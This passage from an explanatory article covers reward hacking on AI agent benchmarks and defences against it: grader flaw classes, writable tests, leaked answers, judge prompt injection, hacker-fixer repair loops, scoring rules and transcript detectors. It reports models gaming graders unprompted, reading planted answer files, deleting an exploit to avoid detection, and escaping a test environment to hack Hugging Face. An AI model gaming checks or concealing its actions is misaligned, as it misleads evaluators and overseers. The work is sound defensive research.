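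A correct reference can pass even when the grader doesn't match the instructions. Anthropic describes METR tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it. If the stated score were 0.90, a reference that scored 0.95 would correctly pass and a near-miss at 0.85 would correctly fail. Only an attempt that scored exactly 0.90 would reveal the error. One of the alternative solutions should therefore do exactly what the instructions require and no more.

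METR (2026) changed or removed tasks when it revised its task suite for version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of tasks an agent can complete. Most of these tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to pass without doing the work.

### A repair that blocked a standard method

Zhong and colleagues showed how much damage a developer can do by checking repairs to a grader only against the reference solution. They had one AI agent attack KernelBench's grader and another repair it after each successful attack. Both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and all 100 tasks shared the same grading code. To save time, the researchers accepted a repair if the reference solution still passed.

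One repair disabled a part of Python that attackers could use to inspect the grader. This also broke `load_inline`, a standard PyTorch function for compiling custom GPU code. Many agents would use `load_inline` because the example in the task's instructions used it. The reference solution never did, so it still passed, and the researchers' check didn't detect the problem.

To measure the effect, Zhong and colleagues collected attacks on one task, square matrix multiplication, and legitimate solutions to it. They ran the same submissions through each version of the grader, so any change in the pass rates came from the grader. The attacks in the table are those that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised without hints.

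| Grader | Attacks that passed | Legitimate solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Legitimate solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After round 11 | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| After round 13, the last | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Last version, with two repairs relaxed | 0% | 98% | 92% |

After round 8, the grader rejected every legitimate solution, though it appeared secure because it also rejected every attack. In round 11, the repairing agent wrote its own test program with `load_inline`, found that it failed, and narrowed the repair. But the tasks shared their repairs, and the next two rounds brought back the broad version from tasks where nobody had run such a test.

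After the last round, the researchers showed the repairing agent that legitimate solutions were failing and had it relax the repairs. The agent restored the disabled part of Python and removed a form of isolation that interfered with solutions written directly for Nvidia's mathematics library. Attacks still succeeded 0% of the time, so on this task the grader could stop every attack in the collection without rejecting nearly every legitimate solution. Any developer can expose such faults the same way, by saving a varied set of correct solutions and running all of them after every repair.

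A single new solution isn't enough to show that a repaired task still passes legitimate attempts as often as before. In a similar experiment on Terminal-Bench, the researchers accepted a repair only if a model could still solve the task, but the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. By the researchers' test, a drop this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, but the test treats three attempts at the same task as independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The share of tasks with at least one pass fell from 84.4% to 74.0%, which could more easily be due to chance.

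In one of these tasks, the agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no results. Some attacks falsely reported that the calculation had finished successfully, so the repaired grader compared the program's intermediate calculations with the reference solution's. This stopped those attacks, but it also failed agents that added regularization, a common technique that changes the calculation to keep the model from fitting its data too closely. If the instructions allow regularization, the grader should instead test the program's predictions, with a tolerance wide enough to accept correct programs with or without it.

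## How agents pass without doing the task

An agent uses a *bypass*, or reward hack, when it passes without doing the task because of a flaw in the grader or the environment. An agent that passes the logistic-regression task by falsely reporting a finished calculation has used one. The seaborn patch that failed on missing values was also a false pass, but it wasn't a bypass, because it was a real attempt at the repair and the tests didn't catch the mistake. A bypass can be unintentional, as when an agent that sends only empty replies passes some τ-bench tasks.

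An agent can bypass a grader by satisfying a weak check. In the kettle task, a $5 refund passes if the grader checks only that the status is "processed". An agent can also find the answer, for example in an answer key that the developer left in a folder the agent can open. It can also alter what the grader reads or runs, for example by writing "processed" into the refunds table without sending any money.

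These routes need different fixes. A stricter check stops the $5 refund, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying the answer key, because the copied result is correct. If the agent can change the grader's evidence, even a very strict check may pass false evidence.

It isn't always clear whether an agent has bypassed a task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to capture a program's network traffic and report which addresses it contacted. The agent read the addresses in the program's source code instead, and the grader checked only the list. This is a bypass if the developer wanted to test traffic capture, but a sensible shortcut if the developer only needed the addresses. The instructions should state whether the agent has to capture the traffic.

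### Eight classes of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Each class mainly opens one or two of the routes:

| Flaw class | Route it opens | General example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Altering the grader's evidence or code | The grader runs in the agent's own environment, using programs the agent could have changed |
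| Answers shipped with the test | Finding the answer | The agent can reach the reference solution in a folder or on the web |
| Remote code execution into the grader | Altering the grader's evidence or code | The grader runs part of the agent's answer as code when it should only read it |
| Prompt injection of a judge | Altering the grader's evidence or code | The agent's report contains an instruction addressed to the judge |
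| Weak string matching | Satisfying a weak check | A reply that lists every possible answer passes because one of them is right |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | Satisfying a weak check | The grader checks that a report exists but not what it contains |
| Trusting untrusted output | Altering the grader's evidence or code | The grader takes test results from a file that the agent could have edited |
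| Excessive permissions | Finding the answer, or altering evidence or code | The agent has administrator rights or internet access that the task doesn't need |

A flaw may be harmless until it combines with another. For instance, internet access doesn't help an agent cheat unless something useful, such as the answer, is online. An isolation failure can also give an agent more than one way to cheat, because an agent that shares an environment with the grader may be able to both read and change the tests.

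### Writable tests and leaked answers

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. The password kept the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that an agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without completing a single job. They don't report any agent doing this.

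Agents have found leaked answers in SWE-bench, because the copy of the project that comes with each task could include version history containing the later change that fixed the bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from this history.

If those copied answers counted as failures, the score would fall to about 61%. The model might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its score without the leak could lie anywhere between that and the original score. The copying is a problem because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can write a fix, although a programmer at work would be right to use an existing one.

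Answers can also leak from places other than version history. Zhong and colleagues mention a similar leak in Commit0, another coding benchmark, which nobody had noticed until researchers compared patterns of agent behaviour. Zhu and colleagues note that in KernelBench, the correct output could remain in the graphics processor's memory, where a submitted program could read it.

### What agents can do when told to cheat

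Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and writes a program to exploit them. The program is meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. It must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal trial.

BenchJack's programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The exception was AgentBench, a varied collection of tasks, where the program bypassed every task in the database section. On eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw let the program alter what the grader read or ran. The other two, MLE-bench and WebArena, had both exposed answers and weak checks.

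The tool also logged 219 separate flaws. This count is a poor guide to how much of a score is at risk, because most of the flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. One isolation failure can expose every task, while dozens of small errors may barely change the total score. The successful programs confirmed the flaws they used, but many of the others are unconfirmed reports from the tool, and some can't produce a pass on their own.

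These results show what an attacker can do after studying the benchmark's code. An agent normally sees only the instructions and its working environment. Zhong and colleagues tested that situation with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on five collections of command-line tasks. They told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and a judge then removed the trials in which an agent had solved it anyway.

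The size of the problem depends on which account of this audit one reads. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published the dataset in April, Zhong and colleagues described it in June, and Zeng and colleagues described it again in October. The three groups overlap, and all report the same 3,632 successful bypasses:

| Account | Tasks tested | Tasks open to bypass | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks open to bypass |
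|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 of 89 (16%) |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 (15%) |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 (53%) |

The totals differ because 1,968 includes duplicates of tasks that appear in more than one collection. The April dataset lists 88 tasks shared by one pair of collections and 20 shared by another, and removing these 108 duplicates leaves 1,860.

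The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to understand. The number from SETA, the largest collection, stayed at 238, while the number from the Terminal-Bench family doubled from 85 to 171. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why in their account of the audit. Until they do, neither 15% nor 53% can be treated as the settled rate for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The bypasses were often simple. Bercovich and colleagues classified 62% of them as work that passes the tests but contains no real logic, and 29% as made-up output. Only 12% replaced or modified system programs. A trial could belong to several categories. One task required the agent to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. The agent's program ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on the disks' names, such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd".

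BenchJack relied much more on altering the grader's evidence or code than the agents in the terminal audit did, probably because it was searching for one program that would work on a whole benchmark. The agents in the audit attacked one task at a time, and exploiting a weak check is often enough to pass a single task.

Agents told to cheat sometimes solve the task properly instead. On tasks already suspected of being open to bypass, Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 42% of its trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. An audit that relied on Opus alone could therefore miss flaws.

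Newer models and better-informed attackers succeed more often. Zeng and colleagues had three models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with their original graders. The table shows the share of attempts that passed and that a judge confirmed as bypasses:

| Attacker | Task instructions only | Given published bypasses as hints | Given the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
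| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

Given only the instructions, Claude Opus 5 bypassed 87% of the tasks at least once. This is well above either figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the tasks differ. An audit therefore gives a minimum count of the tasks that can be bypassed, and a different attacker may bypass tasks that survived it.

An example from KernelBench shows how reading a grader's code can help an agent bypass it. The grader calculates speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. An agent that had read this code slowed down the reference program, and the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues found that agents with access to the code used this method successfully twice on that task, while agents without access never used it in 49 attempts.

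### What agents do without being told

Agents sometimes cheat on their own initiative, so a grader that they can bypass on request may also give inaccurate scores in ordinary evaluations. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had bypassed the grader without being asked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on its own software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that a task disallows as cheating. It warns that the wording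 of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Detecting such behaviour usually requires someone to read transcripts, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted something that software could detect. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, then recorded whether the agent opened any of those files. Five agents attempted every task under several sets of instructions:

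| Model | No warning | Warned to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

The first column overstates how often the agents knowingly cheated. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, and nobody had told the agents to stay out. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 used the tests to match the required behaviour exactly, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Opening a file also doesn't prove that the agent needed it to pass.

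The second column is better evidence of unwanted behaviour because the warning told agents to avoid a possible vulnerability that would allow an unintended solution. Four models opened the files less often after this warning, but still did so in 12% to 25% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often, but the increase could be due to chance because each condition had fewer than 90 trials. In one of its trials, it considered whether using the reference solution would be an exploit and concluded that it was "valid problem-solving".

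An agent can interpret even a clear ban narrowly. When the instructions prohibited reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts in one trial, then reasoned that the ban covered reading files but not running them.

Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. But half of the agents that opened them under the general warning did so in the first quarter of the trial, so this was often not a last resort. The recorded rates exclude any bypass that didn't involve the planted folder.

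A model's cheating rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folders but least often on ImpossibleBench. To know how often an agent will bypass a particular grader, a developer has to measure it on that grader.

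Some models have also hidden what they did, or tried to. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic risk report in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview ran an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which a model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A check of the final state could miss an exploit that the agent had already removed.

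In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being evaluated broke into systems outside the test environment, hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roth and colleagues cite the incident among their evidence that frontier models can exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities to complete tasks in unintended ways. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an account titled *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just following instructions*. A single incident doesn't show how often agents would do this during ordinary work.

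### How to score trials that cheated

When a developer finds cheating, the affected trials still need a score. Suppose an agent has S honest successes, F honest failures and C trials in which it cheated. The developer can calculate its success rate in three ways:

- Count cheating as failure: S / (S + F + C)
- Discard the trials that cheated: S / (S + F)
- Count cheating as success: (S + C) / (S + F + C)

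With 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 trials that cheated, these give 50%, 62.5% and 70%.

How cheating was counted made a far larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, its standard rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). It rose to 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR discarded the cheating trials, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

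The estimate moved so much partly because discarding the trials in which the agent cheated left no data for several of the longest tasks. Results on those tasks have a large influence because METR calculates the horizon from how success declines as tasks get longer. The missing data also explains the very wide interval.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

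Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for someone deciding whether to use an agent for a job. If a shop's agent marks refunds as "processed" without paying them, customers will be unhappy. The rule also removes the leaderboard reward for cheating.

This rule is less suitable for measuring what a model can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That ranking partly reflects how often each model cheats. A developer testing for a dangerous ability shouldn't rely on this rule alone, because a score that is too low could be falsely reassuring.

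Discarding trials in which an agent cheated gives a fair estimate only if the agent would have succeeded in them without cheating as often as it did in the others. This is unlikely if agents cheat more on hard tasks, as they did in Roth and colleagues' experiment. The remaining trials are then easier than the full set, so the score is too high. If a task has a leaked answer, removing the task for every model is better than removing only the trials in which a model used the leak.

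Counting cheating as success gives the score the agent would have received if nobody had checked for cheating. The gap between this score and one that doesn't count cheating as success shows how much undetected cheating could inflate results from the same grader. The score that includes cheating shouldn't be the headline result for a task the agent was supposed to do honestly. If the bypass itself required skill, such as finding an unknown security flaw, the developer can report it separately as evidence of a different ability.

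The best remedy is to fix the flaw and rerun the affected tasks for every model. When that isn't possible, developers should publish the number of trials in which the agent cheated and the results under both the strict and the lenient rule.

None of these rules corrects for undetected cheating. Bercovich and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for bypasses in transcripts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest trials, it caught 82% of the bypasses when the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, but only 44% when they included just actions and results. The missed trials still count as honest successes, so even a score that treats all detected cheating as failure can be too high.

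## Building graders that resist bypassing

Searching transcripts for cheating catches only some of it, so developers should first leave agents as little to exploit as possible. In the kettle task, the grader could run on a different machine from the agent and check for the $60 in the payment provider's records rather than in the shop's refunds table, which the agent may be able to edit. The answer key would be stored where the agent can't access it.

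### Separating the grader from the agent

An agent usually works in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Some harnesses run the tests in that same container after the agent finishes, so anything the agent changed there can affect the results. A safer harness starts a second container from a clean copy of the environment, adds the tests, copies in the files the task asked for, and grades those. If the agent replaced a test or a system program in the first container, the grade is unaffected because the grader never uses the replacement.

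The list of files to copy matters as much as the second container. If the task asks for one program, the harness should copy only that program, because the rest of the folder might contain altered tests or a settings file that the testing software loads automatically.

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark developers. These are the main measures for each class:

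| Measure | Flaw it closes |
|---|---|
| Grade in a separate environment, and copy across only the required outputs | Isolation failure |
| Keep tests, answer keys and reference solutions out of the agent's files | Answers shipped with the test |
| Read the agent's answer as data in a fixed format, and never run it as part of the grader | Remote code execution into the grader |
| Mark off the agent's text in the judge's prompt, or send the judge only extracted facts | Prompt injection of a judge |
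| Compare whole answers, and test the comparison with wrong answers that look right | Weak string matching |
| Run an agent that does nothing, and investigate every task it passes | Gaps in the evaluation logic |
| Recalculate results instead of accepting a log or score file the agent could have written | Trusting untrusted output |
| Withhold administrator rights, and allow only the internet access the task needs | Excessive permissions |

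The checklist also has reviewers consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the grader reads. In the kettle task, the agent sets the ticket's status itself, so a "resolved" status proves very little. A $60 payment in the provider's records is much better evidence.

A second container gives less protection when the agent's product is a program, because the grader has to run it. Zeng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent repairs a program that shuts down a set of worker processes. The tests checked a log for shutdown messages, which a submission could write without shutting anything down. After the grader was changed to watch the processes themselves, new attacks altered the workers or started fake ones. The final version of the grader ran the submission without administrator rights and stored the real workers where the submission couldn't change them. Claude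 Opus 5, given the grader's code, bypassed the original grader in all three attempts but failed in all three against the final version.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Isolation doesn't help if the check itself is too weak, like one that accepts a $5 refund for a $60 kettle. These weaknesses vary by task, and a benchmark can have hundreds of tasks, so researchers have automated the search for them. Zhong and colleagues published the first version of an automated loop in June 2026. In this loop, one model, the hacker, tries to pass without doing the task. Another, the fixer, repairs the grader. A solver then attempts the task without cheating to check that the grader still accepts correct work.

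Zeng and colleagues' October version adds separate grading and stricter checks on each repair. It works like this:

1. The harness runs the reference solution in a disposable container and notes which files it changed. It uses them to draw up the list of outputs to copy into a separate grading container.
2. The hacker gets the task, the grader's code and the list of outputs. It has three attempts to pass without doing the work.
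3. If an attempt passes, a judge decides whether it was a bypass or an honest solution. Only a bypass goes to the fixer.
4. The fixer reads the record of the attack, the reference solution and some saved honest solutions. It then changes the grader, the list of outputs or the agent's environment.
5. A reviewing model compares the old and new versions. It rejects a repair that hides the tests, weakens a check without replacing it, or changes what counts as doing the task.
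6. The harness replays every saved honest solution, and all of them have to pass.
7. A solver that has seen only the original instructions attempts the task and also has to pass. If the harness can replay its solution, it joins the saved ones.
8. If the repair clears steps 5 to 7, the loop returns to step 2 with the new version. Otherwise the fixer gets the reasons and tries again, up to a limit.

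The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if all three attacks fail on a task that has already had a repair.

Replaying old solutions can't catch every problem with a repair, so step 7 requires a new solution. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. A repair shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. The new solver had split its program into two files, and the shortened list left one of them out, so its honest solution failed. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the rest of the repair.

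The hacker can read the grader's code, which an agent normally can't. This access compensates for a weak hacker, since the loop is meant to protect graders from models stronger than the ones it runs on. On Terminal-Bench, the loop ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than the three models Zeng and colleagues used to test the resulting graders.

### Results on Terminal-Bench

The test covered 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded, first when it worked honestly and then when it was told to cheat. The last five rows show versions of the method with part of it removed.

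| Grader | Honest success | Attack, no hints | Attack, published bypasses as hints | Attack, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate grading and full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Loop without separate grading | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Hacker can't read the grader's code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
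| Fixer can't change the list of outputs | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| One repair, based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Loop without steps 5 to 7 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separate grading alone more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints, and the success rate of honest attempts didn't fall. The published bypasses mostly interfere with programs that the grader runs, so separation made many of them useless. Opus's attacks then succeeded less often with the hints than without them, perhaps because the hints led it towards attacks that no longer worked.

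Separation did little against an attacker who could read the grader's code, because it left the weak checks in place. The loop's repairs reduced successful attacks of this kind to 63.1% of trials, but at least one of three attempts still succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks. That is a serious weakness for a public benchmark, since an agent with internet access might be able to look up the grader.

Without hints or code, a setup closer to an ordinary evaluation, Opus bypassed the repaired graders in 12.1% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's bypass rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2%.

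Repeated rounds worked better than a single repair, and a task about Astropy, a library for astronomers, suggests why. The agent had to fix a calculation, and the first successful attack was to submit altered tests along with the fix. The fixer responded by having the harness copy only the file that needed changing. Later attacks tampered with the function that compares results, invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and each led to another repair. When Opus could see the code, it passed all three times against the single-repair version and never against the final one. But the full loop cost about six times as much as the single repair, so the extra search may account for part of its advantage.

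Zeng and colleagues estimate that the full loop cost $1.45 per task, excluding some calls they didn't record. This is cheap compared with having an engineer examine every grader.

The 102 tasks don't represent Terminal-Bench as a whole, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and bypass. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which passes counted as bypasses, including its own passes, so the true attack rates are higher if it missed any.

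### Repairing benchmarks that share one environment

Wang and colleagues tested repairs using BenchJack, their tool for attacking benchmarks. They had a coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The original bypasses almost always stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could bypass fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

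The four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could bypass fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that repairs hold on benchmarks with good isolation, fixed scoring rules and structured answers. They argue that if the agent and grader run in the same process, the developer has to separate them because a patch can't restore the boundary.

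Their experiment supports this only loosely. They identified the common design features after seeing which repairs held, and their own audit lists isolation failure as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro, one of the four benchmarks. They also don't report in the main results whether honest solutions still passed.

Zeng and colleagues' results are better evidence for the same conclusion, because they ran the loop on the same tasks with and without separate grading. After the loop finished, published bypasses still succeeded in 82.0% of trials without separate grading, compared with 5.2% with it. Terminal-Bench was therefore repairable, but the grader had to be moved out of the agent's container first. A developer whose tests run in that container should move them before spending money on a search for individual flaws.

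### What tighter grading costs

An attack success rate means little without the honest success rate, because a grader can stop every attack by failing every submission, as a repaired KernelBench grader did. When Zeng and colleagues removed all checks on grader repairs, attacks succeeded less often than with the full loop, but honest success fell to 71.2%. Most of that drop had happened by the second round.

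The full loop did much less harm. After separation, its repairs reduced Opus's honest passes from 289 to 279 out of 306, which could be partly chance. The drop was larger on 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA, where Opus's honest success rate fell from 96.3% to 90.3% and Gemini's from 92.5% to 84.5%. These figures count every pass by an agent told to work honestly, so a few of the lost passes may have been bypasses that the grader correctly rejected.

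Whether the repairs reduce the total number of wrong verdicts depends on how often the agent cheats. Let c be the share of trials in which it attempts a bypass. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop prevented about 18 false passes per 100 such attempts, in addition to those that separation had already stopped. It also added up to 3.3 false fails per 100 honest trials. The two balance when:

18c = 3.3(1 − c)

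This gives c ≈ 0.15. If the agent attempts a bypass in fewer than about 15% of trials, the repairs could create more errors than they remove. They may still be worth making, because a false pass rewards cheating and the next model may cheat more. Developers can also read failed trials to find false fails, and then relax the check. Separate grading has no such trade-off in these results, so it is the obvious first measure.

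Some false fails are avoidable. Zeng and colleagues instruct the fixer to test what a program does instead of searching its text for patterns.

### Why surviving attacks isn't proof

The loop labels a task "robust" when its last three attacks fail, but this can easily happen by luck. If each attack has an independent 30% chance of success, all three will fail 34% of the time. In general, if n attacks have all failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is:

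1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three attacks on a task all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attacker's success rate is still 63%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Across Terminal-Bench, SETA and KernelBench, Opus bypassed 295 tasks without hints before the repairs. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them, but it would probably bypass some of those with more attempts.

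The formula also assumes that later attackers resemble the one in the test. In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiments, the hacker couldn't read the grader's code and the tasks didn't share repairs, and the hacker ran out of successful attacks after two rounds. The researchers then regraded a set of attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, and 61% passed, the same share as before the repairs.

A search for flaws can lead to several good repairs and still miss one. In another KernelBench task, the agent had to write a faster program for averaging numbers on a graphics processor. The hacker tampered with the reference answers, copied them, and altered the reference program. It then submitted programs that calculated properly only when the grader was checking, or that calculated one answer and reused it. Five repairs stopped these attacks, and the next three attacks failed. Claude Opus 5 later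 moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, and because the grader timed only the graphics processor, the program looked extremely fast.

Isolation provides a stronger guarantee for the attacks it covers. An agent that can't write to the tests can't change them, however inventive it is. But the isolation software can have flaws, and the models that hacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment. Developers who publish a claim that a grader is secure should state which model attacked it, how many times, and what it could see. They should also repeat the attacks when a stronger model comes out.

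### Checking transcripts for cheating

Developers also need a way to catch the bypasses that still work, usually a judge that reads transcripts. For each trial, the judge returns a probability that the agent cheated. The harness flags trials above a chosen threshold, and people read those transcripts before anyone changes a score.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models as detectors of cheating on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The two best models that covered all six datasets were right more than 93% of the time. On the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, which most resemble agent trials, the four best models with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, mainly because they missed more cheating. Those datasets also differ from the others in the kinds of cheating and in how people labelled them, so length and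 tool use may not be the whole cause. The test excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), so it left out the longest trials.

The detectors wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of honest examples. Even the lowest rate causes problems if cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trials involve cheating and a detector catches 18 of them. With a false-positive rate of 2.2%, it also flags about 22 honest trials, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Someone can read all 40 flagged transcripts in a few days. At 35.3%, there would be about 346 false flags, and reading them all would defeat the detector's purpose.

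A detector may also depend on seeing the agent's reasoning, as GPT-5.4 did in Bercovich and colleagues' test. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash became slightly worse at separating cheating from honest work (its AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950), and GPT-5 Nano's performance didn't change. A small Qwen model improved from 0.779 to 0.849, possibly because the agents' justifications had misled it. Developers should test their own detector with and without the reasoning.

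*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much worse detection. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the paper's 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest, and software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 had the highest "detection rate", 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. Models had more trouble with cheating that they could recognise only by understanding what the work meant.

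The 63% is the average of two F1 scores, one for cheating and one for honest work, not the share of cheating that GPT-5.2 caught. A coin toss would score about 50%, so the result for single transcripts is very poor. The transcripts may be easier than this suggests, though. They are one of the two tool-use datasets in *RH-Detect*. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.2% on the two combined, so it must have been right on at least about 64% of these transcripts, even if it got every one in the other dataset right. The two studies gave their detectors different instructions, which could explain much of the gap.

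Two model judges can make the same mistake, so using both doesn't remove the need for human review. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether the agent had cheated in 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The judges agreed on 23 of these, but people disagreed with their shared verdict on five of those 23. That share would be lower in a random sample.

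*PROBE* (2026) studies a related problem, policy breaches by tool-using agents, and shows how many false flags a judge can produce. The judge flagged 159 of 207 cases, but people confirmed only 38 of those flags. It missed only four of the breaches that people found, so its flags could narrow the search, but they were too unreliable to serve as final verdicts. *PROBE* also used the judge's flags to reward a model being trained to provoke such breaches. With one training method, flags for one kind of breach rose from 133 to 302, but a code-based check confirmed none of them. The model had apparently learned to trigger the judge instead of provoking more breaches, so models can learn to bypass detectors as well as graders when trained against them.

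People who check flags should find the action that produced the pass and decide whether the instructions allowed it. They should also read a random sample of unflagged passes. In the terminal audit, Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a flagged bypass and found no false flags. This suggests that the bypasses they counted were real, but it doesn't measure how many the judge missed.

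A team can measure missed cheating more directly by giving the judge transcripts in which people have already found it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating ML for Science*, where agents try to improve scientific models. In a pilot, the agents worked on the original research code, calculated their own scores, and gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Some chose a favourable part of the test data, and others changed the scoring script or wrote in the answers. For the main experiment, the researchers cleaned up the code and withheld the test data. A separate agent ran the submitted models on that data, and a third agent audited the transcripts.

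The auditors flagged no run in the main experiment. They had flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot, so they can detect some cheating, but those cases were severe and the auditors might miss subtler ones. The researchers also changed the code, data access and scoring together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the agent from its grader.

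## Combining graders and repeated attempts into one score

A refund trial can pass the database check but fail on tone, and an agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt. To report one score, developers need a rule for combining the graders' results on each trial and another for combining results across a task's trials. Both rules change how much the graders' errors affect the score.

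### Three rules for a single trial

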